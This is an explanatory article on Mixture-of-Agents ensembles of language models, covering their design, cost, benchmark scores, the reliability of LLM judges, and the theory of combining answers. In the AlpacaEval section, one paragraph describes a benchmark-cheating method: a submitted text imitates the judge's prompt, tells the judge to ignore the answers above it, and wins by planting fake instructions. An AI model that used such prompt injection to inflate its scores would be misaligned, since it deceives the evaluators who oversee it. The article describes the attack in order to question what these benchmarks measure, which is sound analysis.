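# Layered Ensembles of Language Models: How They Work, Why They Help and How to Measure What They Can Do

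## How a stack of language models produces one answer

A layered ensemble is a set of large language models arranged in stages. The models in the first stage each answer the same question. The models in each later stage read the previous stage's answers and write new ones. The last stage has a single model, whose answer goes to the user. The ensemble requires no retraining, only additional inference compute, which is the computation used to answer a question.

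The best-known design is Mixture-of-Agents (MoA), which Wang, Wang and colleagues described in a June 2024 preprint and published in final form as *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2025). Most of them worked at Together AI, a company that sells access to open models. Their stack of only open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The score is a length-controlled win rate, which measures how often an LLM judge (a language model that compares answers) prefers the system's answer to a fixed reference answer, with a correction for length. The models are now outdated, and the claim behind the score matters more. According to Wang and colleagues, a language model tends to write a better answer after reading other models' answers, even when those answers are worse than what it would have written alone,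 an effect they named "collaborativeness". Much of the later research is in effect a dispute over whether worse answers really do help.

(The word "agent" promises more than the design contains. Each agent in MoA is one call to a language model, with no tools and no memory of earlier questions.)

### Prompts, temperature and borrowed answers

A language model continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by T before converting them into probabilities, so lowering T makes the most likely token even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and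 20% at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 88% and 12% at T = 0.7, and near zero the software almost always picks the first. A 500-token answer takes 500 draws, and each draw affects everything after it, so the same model can reason differently and reach a different answer when given the same question again.

This variation between repeated samples from one model is in-model diversity. Cross-model diversity comes from using different models, and it can be large. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) compared 11 open models on 5,000 instructions, and the model that won most often came first on only 21% of them. MoA can use either kind of diversity. Wang and colleagues tried panels of different models and panels of repeated samples from one model at temperature 0.7. Researchers now call the one-model version Self-MoA.

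Prompts and answers are both plain text, so a short program can paste one model's answer into another model's prompt. Averaging several models' next-token probabilities as the text grows is harder, because one model's list of tokens does not match another's. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for this averaging. Passing whole answers avoids the mismatch, so a program can combine models from competing companies through their ordinary public interfaces.

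A proposer is a model whose answer is passed to other models. An aggregator is a model that reads several answers, called candidates, and writes one answer. The panel for a given question is the set of proposers, or the set of samples from a single proposer. One model can serve as both proposer and aggregator.

### Mixture-of-Agents, layer by layer

In the first layer, n models receive only the user's question and answer it independently. A program numbers the answers from 1 to n and places them under a fixed instruction, the Aggregate-and-Synthesize prompt, followed by the question. Every model in the second layer receives this text and writes a new answer. The program formats the new answers the same way and sends them to the third layer. This continues to the final layer, where one aggregator writes the answer that the user sees.

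Wang and colleagues put the step from one layer to the next into a formula. In plain notation:

```
y_i     = ⊕[ A_i,1(x_i), A_i,2(x_i), ..., A_i,n(x_i) ] + x_1
x_(i+1) = y_i
```

Here x_1 is the user's question, x_i is the text that enters layer i, and A_i,j(x_i) is the answer that model j in that layer writes. The sign ⊕ means wrapping the answers in the prompt, and + means joining texts end to end. The wrapped text y_i becomes the input of the next layer. At the last layer, l, the system returns A_l,1(x_l) without wrapping it.

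In the formula, every layer receives the original question, but each layer's answers go only to the next layer. A third-layer model never sees what the first layer wrote, so any good idea that the second-layer models leave out is lost. *VeriMoA* (2025), an adaptation of the method for hardware design, identifies this loss as a critical weakness of standard MoA.

The prompt is about ninety words of ordinary English. Wang and colleagues ask the model to merge the responses into a single high-quality one, to read them critically because parts may be biased or wrong, and to aim for accuracy, completeness and a clear structure. They also specify that the model's response "should not simply replicate the given answers". The responses are numbered without model names, so an aggregator that also served as a proposer cannot tell from the list's labels which response was its own.

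Later builders have adjusted the wording of the prompt. The prompt in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, forbids any mention of the candidates, because the model otherwise includes remarks about combining the best of several responses in its answer. It also restricts the model to the formatting that the question requires, since models otherwise copy the candidates' formatting. The program shuffles the candidates before prompting the model. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, warn their aggregator that any, all or none of the candidates may be correct.

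A layered ensemble takes little code to build. Together AI's documentation page *Together mixture of agents (MoA)* gives a two-layer version in about fifty lines of Python. Four models answer in parallel at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 512 tokens each, and a fifth call combines their answers. That last call omits the original question, so the aggregator has to infer it from the answers. The three-layer script on the same page includes the question. Temperature settings vary between implementations. In the agent software that Nous Research's *Mixture of Agents* documents, each model runs at its provider's default temperature unless the user sets one.

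### Thirteen calls for one question

The 2024 default uses six models and three layers. If the question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 500 tokens, a model in the second layer receives the six answers and the question, or 6 × 500 + 100 = 3,100 tokens. The final aggregator receives the same amount.

| Stage | Calls | Input tokens per call | Total input | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 6 | 100 | 600 | 3,000 |
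| Layer 2 | 6 | 3,100 | 18,600 | 3,000 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 3,100 | 3,100 | 500 |
| Whole stack | 13 | | 22,300 | 6,500 |
| One model alone | 1 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

The stack generates 13 times as many tokens as a single model and processes 223 times as many as input. The input count excludes the instructions, but a ninety-word prompt read seven times adds fewer than a thousand tokens.

The middle layer uses most of the input tokens because every model in it reads every candidate, so its input grows with the square of the number of models. With twelve models instead of six, the system would need 25 calls and about 80,500 input tokens. Adding a fourth layer to the six-model system would add 18,600 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Without the middle layer, the six-model system needs seven calls and 3,700 input tokens.

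Providers usually charge less for an input token than for an output token, so the gap in price is narrower than 223 to 1. Models that reason at length before answering raise the price again, because each of the thirteen calls may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer. A designer also has to decide whether to include that reasoning in the aggregator's prompt. *Thomson* has one prompt that includes it, with separate labels for reasoning and answer, and one that leaves it out.

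Calls within a layer run at the same time, so thirteen calls do not take thirteen times as long as one. The layers have to run in sequence because an aggregator's prompt contains the complete text of every candidate, so the aggregator cannot begin until the slowest proposer has finished. The user therefore waits for the slowest model in layer one, then the slowest in layer two, then briefly while the final aggregator processes its prompt. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, so the first word appears after about twenty seconds, whereas a single model would have shown it almost at once.

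Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as the method's main limitation. They suggest using fewer layers, since the first round of aggregation brings most of the gain, and mention merging answers chunk by chunk as future work. Together AI's *Together MoA* (2024), the company's announcement of the method, suggested using it immediately for offline processing and producing training data, where nobody is waiting for the first word.

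### Where the mixture-of-experts analogy breaks

The name alludes to mixture-of-experts, a way of building the inside of a single neural network. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built a layer from up to thousands of small sub-networks, the experts, and added a gate, a trained component that assigns each expert a weight. The layer's output is the weighted sum

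```
y = G_1(x)·E_1(x) + G_2(x)·E_2(x) + ... + G_n(x)·E_n(x)
```

where E_j(x) is the list of numbers that expert j computes and G_j(x) is its weight. The gate sets most weights to zero, the network skips those experts, and the choice starts afresh at every position in the text. Many current open models work this way. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models that *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) examines, the gate picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer for each token, and only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters are active at a time.

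Wang and colleagues present MoA as a mixture of experts in which whole language models replace the experts and each model also does the gate's work. The two designs bear some resemblance on paper, since both stack layers and the "+ x_1" in the MoA formula sits where a typical mixture-of-experts layer adds its input back to its output.

MoA otherwise differs from a mixture-of-experts network. Each "expert" in MoA is a complete model that could have answered the question alone. MoA passes text between layers, while a mixture-of-experts network passes activations, the numbers it computes internally. MoA also has no trained gate, meaning no component that has learned from data which model to trust on which question, so the aggregator has to work that out from the candidate answers. Shazeer and colleagues trained the experts and gate together, and the experts specialised as a result, but the developers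 of MoA's models did not train them to work together.

The analogy is misleading about compute. A gate lets most of a network stay idle, whereas standard MoA runs every model on every question. Wang and colleagues call this a dense configuration and note that a sparse one, which would pick models per question, is possible. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a trainable router that chooses agents according to context.

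### Picking an answer or writing a new one

A stack of language models can produce its answer by selection, which returns one of the candidates unchanged by vote, ranking or routing, or by synthesis, in which a model reads the candidates and writes a new answer. Jiang and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 and pointed out that a selected answer can never be better than the best candidate.

This limits how well selection can do. An oracle selector, an imaginary selector that always picks a correct candidate when there is one, fails only on the questions that every model in the panel gets wrong. The share of such questions is the co-failure rate, β, so no selector can score above 1 − β. Zhao and colleagues report results for eight samples from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. A single sample was right 35.7% of the time on average, and at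 least one of the eight was right 61.4% of the time, which puts β at 38.6%. A majority vote scored 45.9%, and the same model, prompted to synthesise, scored 44.9%. Synthesis can in principle score higher than an oracle selector, but even a copy of the model trained specifically to aggregate reached only 50.0%, well below the oracle's 61.4%.

Synthesis can pass the ceiling because a new answer may be right when every candidate is wrong, and *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports such cases. These cases are hard to interpret because an aggregator that reads eight wrong solutions and produces a right one may have combined correct parts of them, or may just have solved the problem on a further attempt. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) separates the two explanations with a control called the fresh solve, in which the same model answers again under the same output limit without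 seeing any candidates. The aggregator may also add nothing new. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites findings that synthesised outputs often amount to a copy of one input.

The advantage of synthesis also depends on the type of task. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two approaches directly and found that synthesis did much better on open-ended research, where useful material is scattered across several attempts. The gap was smaller on search tasks, where an attempt tends to be clearly right or wrong.

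MoA draws on several earlier methods. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning from one model and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%, but it needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers. LLM-Blender uses a trained ranker to compare the answers of 11 models in pairs, then a second model, fine-tuned to fuse answers, to combine the top three. MoA also fuses answers, but without this training. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their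 own, usually with three copies and two rounds. Debate has no separate aggregator, and the copies almost always converge on a common answer.

### Why this matters for testing what AI can do

Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance, so that a test does not understate what it can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns that evaluators may miss abilities that a model does not display under default settings, or overstate its abilities by overfitting their elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target as the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with fine-tuning, better prompts or more inference compute. If somebody discovers a stronger elicitation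 technique after release, the model may turn out to lack adequate safeguards.

Testing language models one at a time can miss what a stack of them can do. Suppose evaluators competently test six models separately and clear each one. If the six together can do something that none can do alone, the evaluators' conclusion is wrong for anyone with access to all six, even though each test was sound. No single developer is well placed to notice this, since the stack may include competitors' models.

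This concern predates MoA. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training and estimated that most of them helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. More recently, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, described a 4-billion-parameter model that performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly aggregating its own answers. They acknowledge, however, that most systems built on top of frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier, so an evaluator cannot assume that a stack will beat its best member.

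Evaluators have not settled how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on an agent's compute changes its measured capability, so any single score partly reflects how much compute the evaluator allowed. Goemans and colleagues describe developers shifting from asking what a model can do in absolute terms to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. Thirteen calls are a small amount by that standard, and an actor needs accounts with a few providers and a short script to make them.

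## The 2024 benchmark results and what they measured

Most of Wang and colleagues' evidence for collaborativeness is scores from an LLM judge, so its value depends on both how high the scores are and what they measure.

### How AlpacaEval 2.0 scores an answer

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 instructions. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, trace them to five older test sets, the largest of which contributed 252. The system under test answers each instruction once. A program pairs each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote in advance, puts the two in random order and prompts GPT-4 Turbo to judge them. The judge outputs the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo itself scores 50% by definition.

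The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and its win rate fell to 22.9%. When they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

```
P(judge prefers m) = logistic( model term + length term + instruction term )
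length term        = φ · tanh( (len_m − len_b) / s )
```

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ is a weight fitted for each model. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions. This rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model if both answers were equally long. With the same two prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

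The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues cite the 0.98 as evidence that the score tracks human preference, but that figure measures agreement on how models rank, and the judge may still disagree with people about individual answers. The benchmark is also least dependable for comparing models of similar ability. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* reports that the performance of automatic benchmarks declines sharply in such comparisons.

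### The scores

The six open models in the default stack were Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen1.5-72B from Alibaba, WizardLM-2 8x22B from Microsoft, Llama-3-70B from Meta, Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral and DBRX from Databricks. Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer. A cheaper version, MoA-Lite, had two layers and used Qwen1.5-72B to write the final answer. In another version, GPT-4o wrote it.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
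|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoA with GPT-4o as final aggregator | 65.7% | 78.7% | 90.3% | 9.40 |
| MoA, open models only | 65.1% | 59.8% | 77.4% | 9.25 |
| MoA-Lite | 59.3% | 57.0% | 71.3% | 9.18 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 51.3% | 79.2% | 9.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 46.1% | 82.0% | 9.31 |
| WizardLM | 51.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% | 8.78 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 8.96 |

With only open models, MoA scores higher than GPT-4o on AlpacaEval with or without the length correction, but it scores higher than WizardLM, one of its own members, only with the correction. The correction lowered WizardLM's win rate by 11 points and raised MoA's by 5. Using GPT-4o as the final aggregator raised MoA's raw win rate by 19 points but its length-corrected rate by only 0.6, presumably because GPT-4o wrote much longer answers.

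Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder questions, appears only in the final version of the paper. The open stack scored below both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on this test. The abstract's claim to surpass GPT-4o on Arena-Hard is true only of the stack that includes GPT-4o. The Arena-Hard score is a plain win rate, with no correction for answer length.

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. The top systems all score above 9, which leaves little room to tell them apart. MoA's lead of 0.06 over GPT-4o is smaller than the spread of 0.10 between MoA's three runs.

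FLASK breaks a judge's assessment into twelve skills. MoA scored higher than Qwen1.5-110B alone on robustness, correctness and insightfulness, and higher than GPT-4o on correctness, factuality, insightfulness, completeness and metacognition. It did less well on conciseness. The preprint described MoA's answers as "marginally more verbose", and the final version changed "marginally" to "moderately".

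Wang and colleagues also ran four tests with answer keys, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The table compares MoA-Lite with the best single member on each test.

| Test | Best single member | MoA-Lite | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning) | WizardLM, 74.6% | 76.7% | 2.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | WizardLM, 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 |
| CSQA (common sense) | Qwen1.5-110B, 83.5% | 84.4% | 1.0 |
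| MATH (competition mathematics) | WizardLM, 54.4% | 57.0% | 2.6 |

The stack scored higher on all four, but its lead was much smaller than on AlpacaEval, where MoA-Lite beat its best member by 8 points. The comparison also omits a majority vote over the six answers, which takes less compute than synthesis and works well on questions of this type.

The cost was modest at May 2024 prices, about 0.9 cents per question with one round of aggregation and 3.2 cents with two, or roughly $7 and $25 for all of AlpacaEval. MoA-Lite cost about as much as GPT-4o and less than half as much as GPT-4 Turbo. At a similar cost, two adapted debate methods scored 53.5% and 47.6% after one round, against 61.3% for MoA with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator. That comparison favours MoA somewhat, because the debate methods were designed for short, definite answers and Wang and colleagues had to remove some features to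 adapt them for chat.

### Which parts of the stack mattered

Wang and colleagues tested whether the aggregator did more than select one of the candidate answers. They had Qwen1.5-110B choose one of the six candidates instead of writing a new answer, using a prompt nearly identical to the one AlpacaEval gives its judge. Synthesis scored much higher than this ranker. This is good evidence that synthesis outperforms one selector built from a mid-ranking model, but an oracle selector, which always picks the best candidate, would have been harder to beat.

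The aggregator's text also overlapped more with candidates that the judge rated higher, but the correlation was weak. The text most resembled the candidate that the aggregator itself had written as a proposer in the first layer.

The next experiment varied the number of candidates in a two-layer stack, always with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator.

| Candidates | From different models | All from Qwen1.5-110B |
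|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores rise steadily with the number of candidates and that different models are consistently better than repeated samples. The rise is not quite steady, since three different models did slightly worse than two. The right-hand column deserves more attention than they gave it. Qwen1.5-110B scored 43.9% when it answered alone, 47.8% after reading one answer of its own, and 56.7% after reading six. It scored 61.3% after reading answers from six different models. It could therefore have gained 12.8 of the full panel's 17.4 points without any other model.

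A model's skill as a proposer was a poor guide to its skill as an aggregator. Across the six models, each extra point of solo win rate was associated with a 0.59-point increase in the stack's score when the model was the aggregator and a 0.28-point increase when it was the proposer, which suggests using the best model as the aggregator. This is weak evidence, though, because the regression covers only six models, and WizardLM, which had the highest solo win rate, fell about seven points below the regression line for aggregators.

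An automated search for a better panel selected WizardLM, both Qwen models and three copies of Llama-3, with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator. This panel scored 62.0% on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues compare that with MoA-Lite's 59.3%, but the default panel scored 61.3% with the same aggregator, and the search used 50 of the benchmark's questions to choose the new panel.

### Do weaker answers help?

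The main evidence for collaborativeness is the paper's first figure, in which all six models score higher with candidate answers than without. According to the preprint's caption, the improvement came from responses "from other models". The final version has a more exact caption, according to which each model read the responses of all six. Each therefore saw its own answer, and five also saw WizardLM's, which was better than theirs. The figure cannot separate the effect of weaker answers from that of stronger ones.

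The tables allow a rough test, although Wang and colleagues did not use them for this, and the interpretations below are inferences. The third column below gives each model's AlpacaEval score when it aggregates all six models' answers. The fourth gives the score when Qwen1.5-110B aggregates six samples from that model alone.

| Model | AlpacaEval, alone | As aggregator of all six | As sole proposer | MATH, alone | MATH, as aggregator |
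|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM | 51.3% | 52.9% | 63.8% | 54.4% | 57.4% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 61.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 59.3% | 53.3% | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4% | 45.0% | 60.6% | 45.6% | 58.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9% | 48.4% | 54.8% | 28.2% | 53.4% |

WizardLM, the strongest of the five models, gained 1.6 points. The other four could read WizardLM's better answers and gained between 10.6 and 22.7 points. This is consistent with a model benefiting mainly from answers better than its own.

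Wang and colleagues instead take it as a sign that WizardLM is good at proposing answers but bad at aggregating them. Qwen1.5-110B's score of 61.3% from the same six answers gives this explanation some support. But WizardLM aggregated well on MATH, where it matched Qwen1.5-110B's final score, and it still gained only 3.0 points there, while every other model gained at least 7.0. Every MATH score in the paper is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems. If so, WizardLM's gain amounts to 15 problems.

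WizardLM's result as sole proposer complicates the case for mixing models. On this measure, the aggregator scored 63.8% with six samples from WizardLM, but only 61.3% with the mixed panel, which had one answer each from WizardLM and five other models. The finding that different models beat repeated samples came from a comparison with samples from Qwen1.5-110B, which was not the best proposer available. Later researchers examined this point in controlled comparisons with Self-MoA.

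Other rows support the original claim. Qwen1.5-110B scored 43.9% alone and 60.6% when given only answers from Llama-3, a model well below it on this benchmark. It also improved when given only Qwen1.5-72B's answers or only Mixtral's. Similarly, in an appendix on small models, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 48.5% alone, while the best of its three peers scored 26.1%. When given their answers and its own, it scored 56.5%. It also improved on Arena-Hard, but not on MT-Bench.

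So a model can get a higher score from this judge after reading answers worse than its own. It is less clear whether the weaker models contributed anything. Qwen1.5-110B scored higher with six of its own samples (56.7%) than with six from Qwen1.5-72B, Mixtral or DBRX. Among the weaker models, only Llama-3 provided samples that helped it more than its own did. Much of the benefit may come from having any drafts to revise, along with a prompt that requests a comprehensive reply. The 2024 experiments did not test the model answering from scratch under a similar prompt, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

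### What the judge rewards

Merged answers tend to cover more points. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, where the question is how to become an author, the judge gave the best of the six candidates a 16% chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's answer. It gave the merged answer, a longer list that combined the candidates' steps, a 33% chance. A reader might well prefer the longer list too, but nobody checked whether the extra advice was good.

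Hu and colleagues obtained similar gains without any candidates by asking single models for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. Llama-3-70B's raw win rate rose from 34.3% to 56.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 50% to 70.2%. Controlling for length removed GPT-4 Turbo's entire gain, leaving its win rate at 49.4%. This supports MoA's headline score, which is length-controlled, because asking for detail may not be enough to raise such a score.

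But the same experiment casts doubt on the length correction. Human raters preferred GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers 66.7% of the time, close to the raw rate and 17 points above the length-controlled rate. For concise answers, the length-controlled rate was 24 points higher than the human rate. People like some of the content that makes answers longer, and the correction removes credit for that content as well as for padding.

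Preference is also different from correctness. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench answers that people had compared by preference, all the judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o, a newer model than AlpacaEval's judge, scored only 0.31 on JudgeBench, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88. A 2024-generation judge could therefore match people's preferences about as well as its successors and still be bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

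Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length in any of the 21 judges. Better models may not explain this, because GPT-4o also showed almost no preference and came out only months after AlpacaEval's judge. Their test used one set of answers and one prompt, and they caution against generalising from it. Several judges still favoured an answer because it was shown first or second.

A judge that is rarely swayed by changes in style can also miss changes in substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims either to alter only their style or to make them go beyond their evidence. At a setting where seven judges kept their verdict after about 94% of the stylistic edits, they changed it after only 32% of the edits that overstated the evidence. They were worse at noticing when a claim had become more confident than when it had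 become broader. This matters particularly for synthesis, because an aggregator that drops a candidate's hedges could produce a worse answer without getting a lower score.

The test data have a related weakness. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor given only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge that agrees with those votes may be responding to presentation.

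Judges are also vulnerable to cheating. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "model" that returns the same irrelevant text whatever the instruction. The text imitates the layout of the judge's prompt and contains an order to ignore the answers above, a fake instruction to output nothing, and two empty answers. Faced with two identical blanks, the judge picks the first, which the text labels as the cheating model's answer. With an optimised prefix, this text scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, well above MoA, and 9.55 on MT-Bench. Texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. A high score on these tests therefore does not by itself establish that a system answered the questions, though nothing suggests that MoA cheated.

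### AlpacaEval's standing in 2026

AlpacaEval is now rarely used to evaluate frontier models. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Klu, the last official leaderboard dates from December 2024 and includes no frontier models released in 2026.

Small models had also caught up with the old leaders on AlpacaEval 2.0. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source Models* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on answers written by MoA, which raised its score from 22.3% to 57.2%, almost exactly what GPT-4o had scored in 2024. On Arena-Hard, the fine-tuned model reached 48.3%, compared with GPT-4o's 79.2%. A round of fine-tuning is unlikely to have made an 8-billion-parameter model equal to GPT-4o. More likely, AlpacaEval partly measures a style of answering that small models can learn.

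LLM judges are more common than ever. Norman and colleagues call them the dominant way of evaluating language models, and recommend that anyone deploying a judge first validate it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting how evaluators use LLM judges, lists continuing concerns about the judges' reliability, validity, robustness and bias.

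AlpacaEval's developers never offered it as a measure of a system's capabilities. Dubois and colleagues describe its instructions as relatively simple. The documentation for Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval* warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, that the benchmark should not replace human evaluation in decisions such as whether to release a model, and that it does not measure a model's risks.

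## Theory: how much combining answers can gain

LLM judges score preference, which makes it hard to tell whether combined answers are correct more often. The theory of combining answers avoids this problem by treating every answer as either right or wrong. It also gives limits on how much a panel could gain, which an evaluator can estimate from the models' separate answers before building a system to combine them.

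### When weaker votes help

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Five such models would reach 94.2%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, under which the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time.

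With one model at 90% and two at 60%, the majority vote scores 79.2%, almost 11 points below the strong model alone. Both weaker models are right on 36% of questions, and the vote is then right whatever the strong model answers. Exactly one of them is right on another 48%, where the strong model's answer decides the vote. That answer is correct 90% of the time, which adds 43.2 percentage points.

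Giving every model an equal vote works poorly when some are much more accurate than others. The best weight for an independent voter is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the strong model and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each weak one. The two weak models have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one, and the weighted vote scores 90%, the same as the strong model alone. Six weak models would overrule the strong one only when all six agreed against it, and adding them would raise accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

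So a few much weaker models can help a strong one only if their answers contain more useful information than a vote. A written solution might, because the strong model could check the solution's reasoning, find a case it had missed, or use a disagreement as a reason to recheck its own steps.

Agreement between models is more informative when a question has many possible answers, because they are less likely to agree by accident. Suppose there are ten options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. Two 60% models then agree on the same wrong option only 1.8% of the time, so when they agree with each other but not with the 90% model, they are more likely to be right than it is. Following the pair when it agrees, and the strong model otherwise, gives 92.0% accuracy. The gain depends entirely on wrong answers being spread out, which varies by subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs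 as a Jury*, put the same questions to four models from different developers. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but on 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options.

### Votes by real panels

Real panels mostly behave like the unequal trio. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested all 4,060 trios from a pool of 30 models on MMLU-Pro. In every trio, the other two members were right on some questions that the best one missed, yet the majority vote beat the best member in only 10.0% of trios. That comparison favors the best member, because it is picked with hindsight. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won 18.7% of the time.

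Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so there was little of the splitting among wrong answers that helps the correct one win a vote.

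Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains such losses by counting the questions that only one of two models gets right. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and d the share that only the stronger model gets right. On all other questions the two are both right or both wrong, so d − r is the accuracy gap between them. The weaker model therefore has more chances to replace the stronger model's right answer with a wrong one than to correct its mistakes. For independent models with accuracies of 90% and 60%, r is 6% and d is 36%.

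The outcome then depends on how many of those chances the vote converts. Ali sampled ten open models 24 times each on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, and pooled the votes of each pair, giving the weaker model 40% of the weight. On average, the pooled vote rescued 34% of the answers it could have rescued and spoiled 17% of those it could have spoiled. At these rates, adding the weaker model helps only if r is at least about as large as the accuracy gap. Twenty of the 45 pairs gained, by 2.7 points at most, and the largest gains came from models of similar accuracy that failed on different questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, 11 pairs gained. On a set of digital-forensics tasks, where the accuracy gaps were wide, only seven pairs gained and the average pair lost 3.5 points.

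An ensemble may do poorly under voting even when its models often produce the right answer, so it helps to know how well the best possible selector could do.

### The ceiling on selection

No system that selects one of the panel's answers can score above 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate. If the best model is wrong on a share e of questions, it scores 1 − e alone, and the most that selection can add is

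```
largest gain = (1 − β) − (1 − e) = e − β
```

Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) bases a large measurement on this. Chen traces the ceiling to the "oracle" combiner in Ludmila Kuncheva's 2004 textbook on combining classifiers.

The gain can be small even when β is low. If the best model is wrong on 4% of questions and β is 3%, a perfect selector adds one percentage point. The possible gain is also smaller when the models differ in accuracy. Ali shows that for two models with a fixed average accuracy, each percentage point added to the gap between them lowers the limit on the gain by half a point, because the stronger model is half a point better and leaves fewer errors to fix.

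### Why pairwise correlation does not determine β

Developers often judge a panel by its pairwise error correlation, which measures how much more often two models fail together than chance would predict. A low correlation suggests a high ceiling but does not determine it for panels of three or more models. Chen proves that such panels can have identical pairwise correlations but different values of β.

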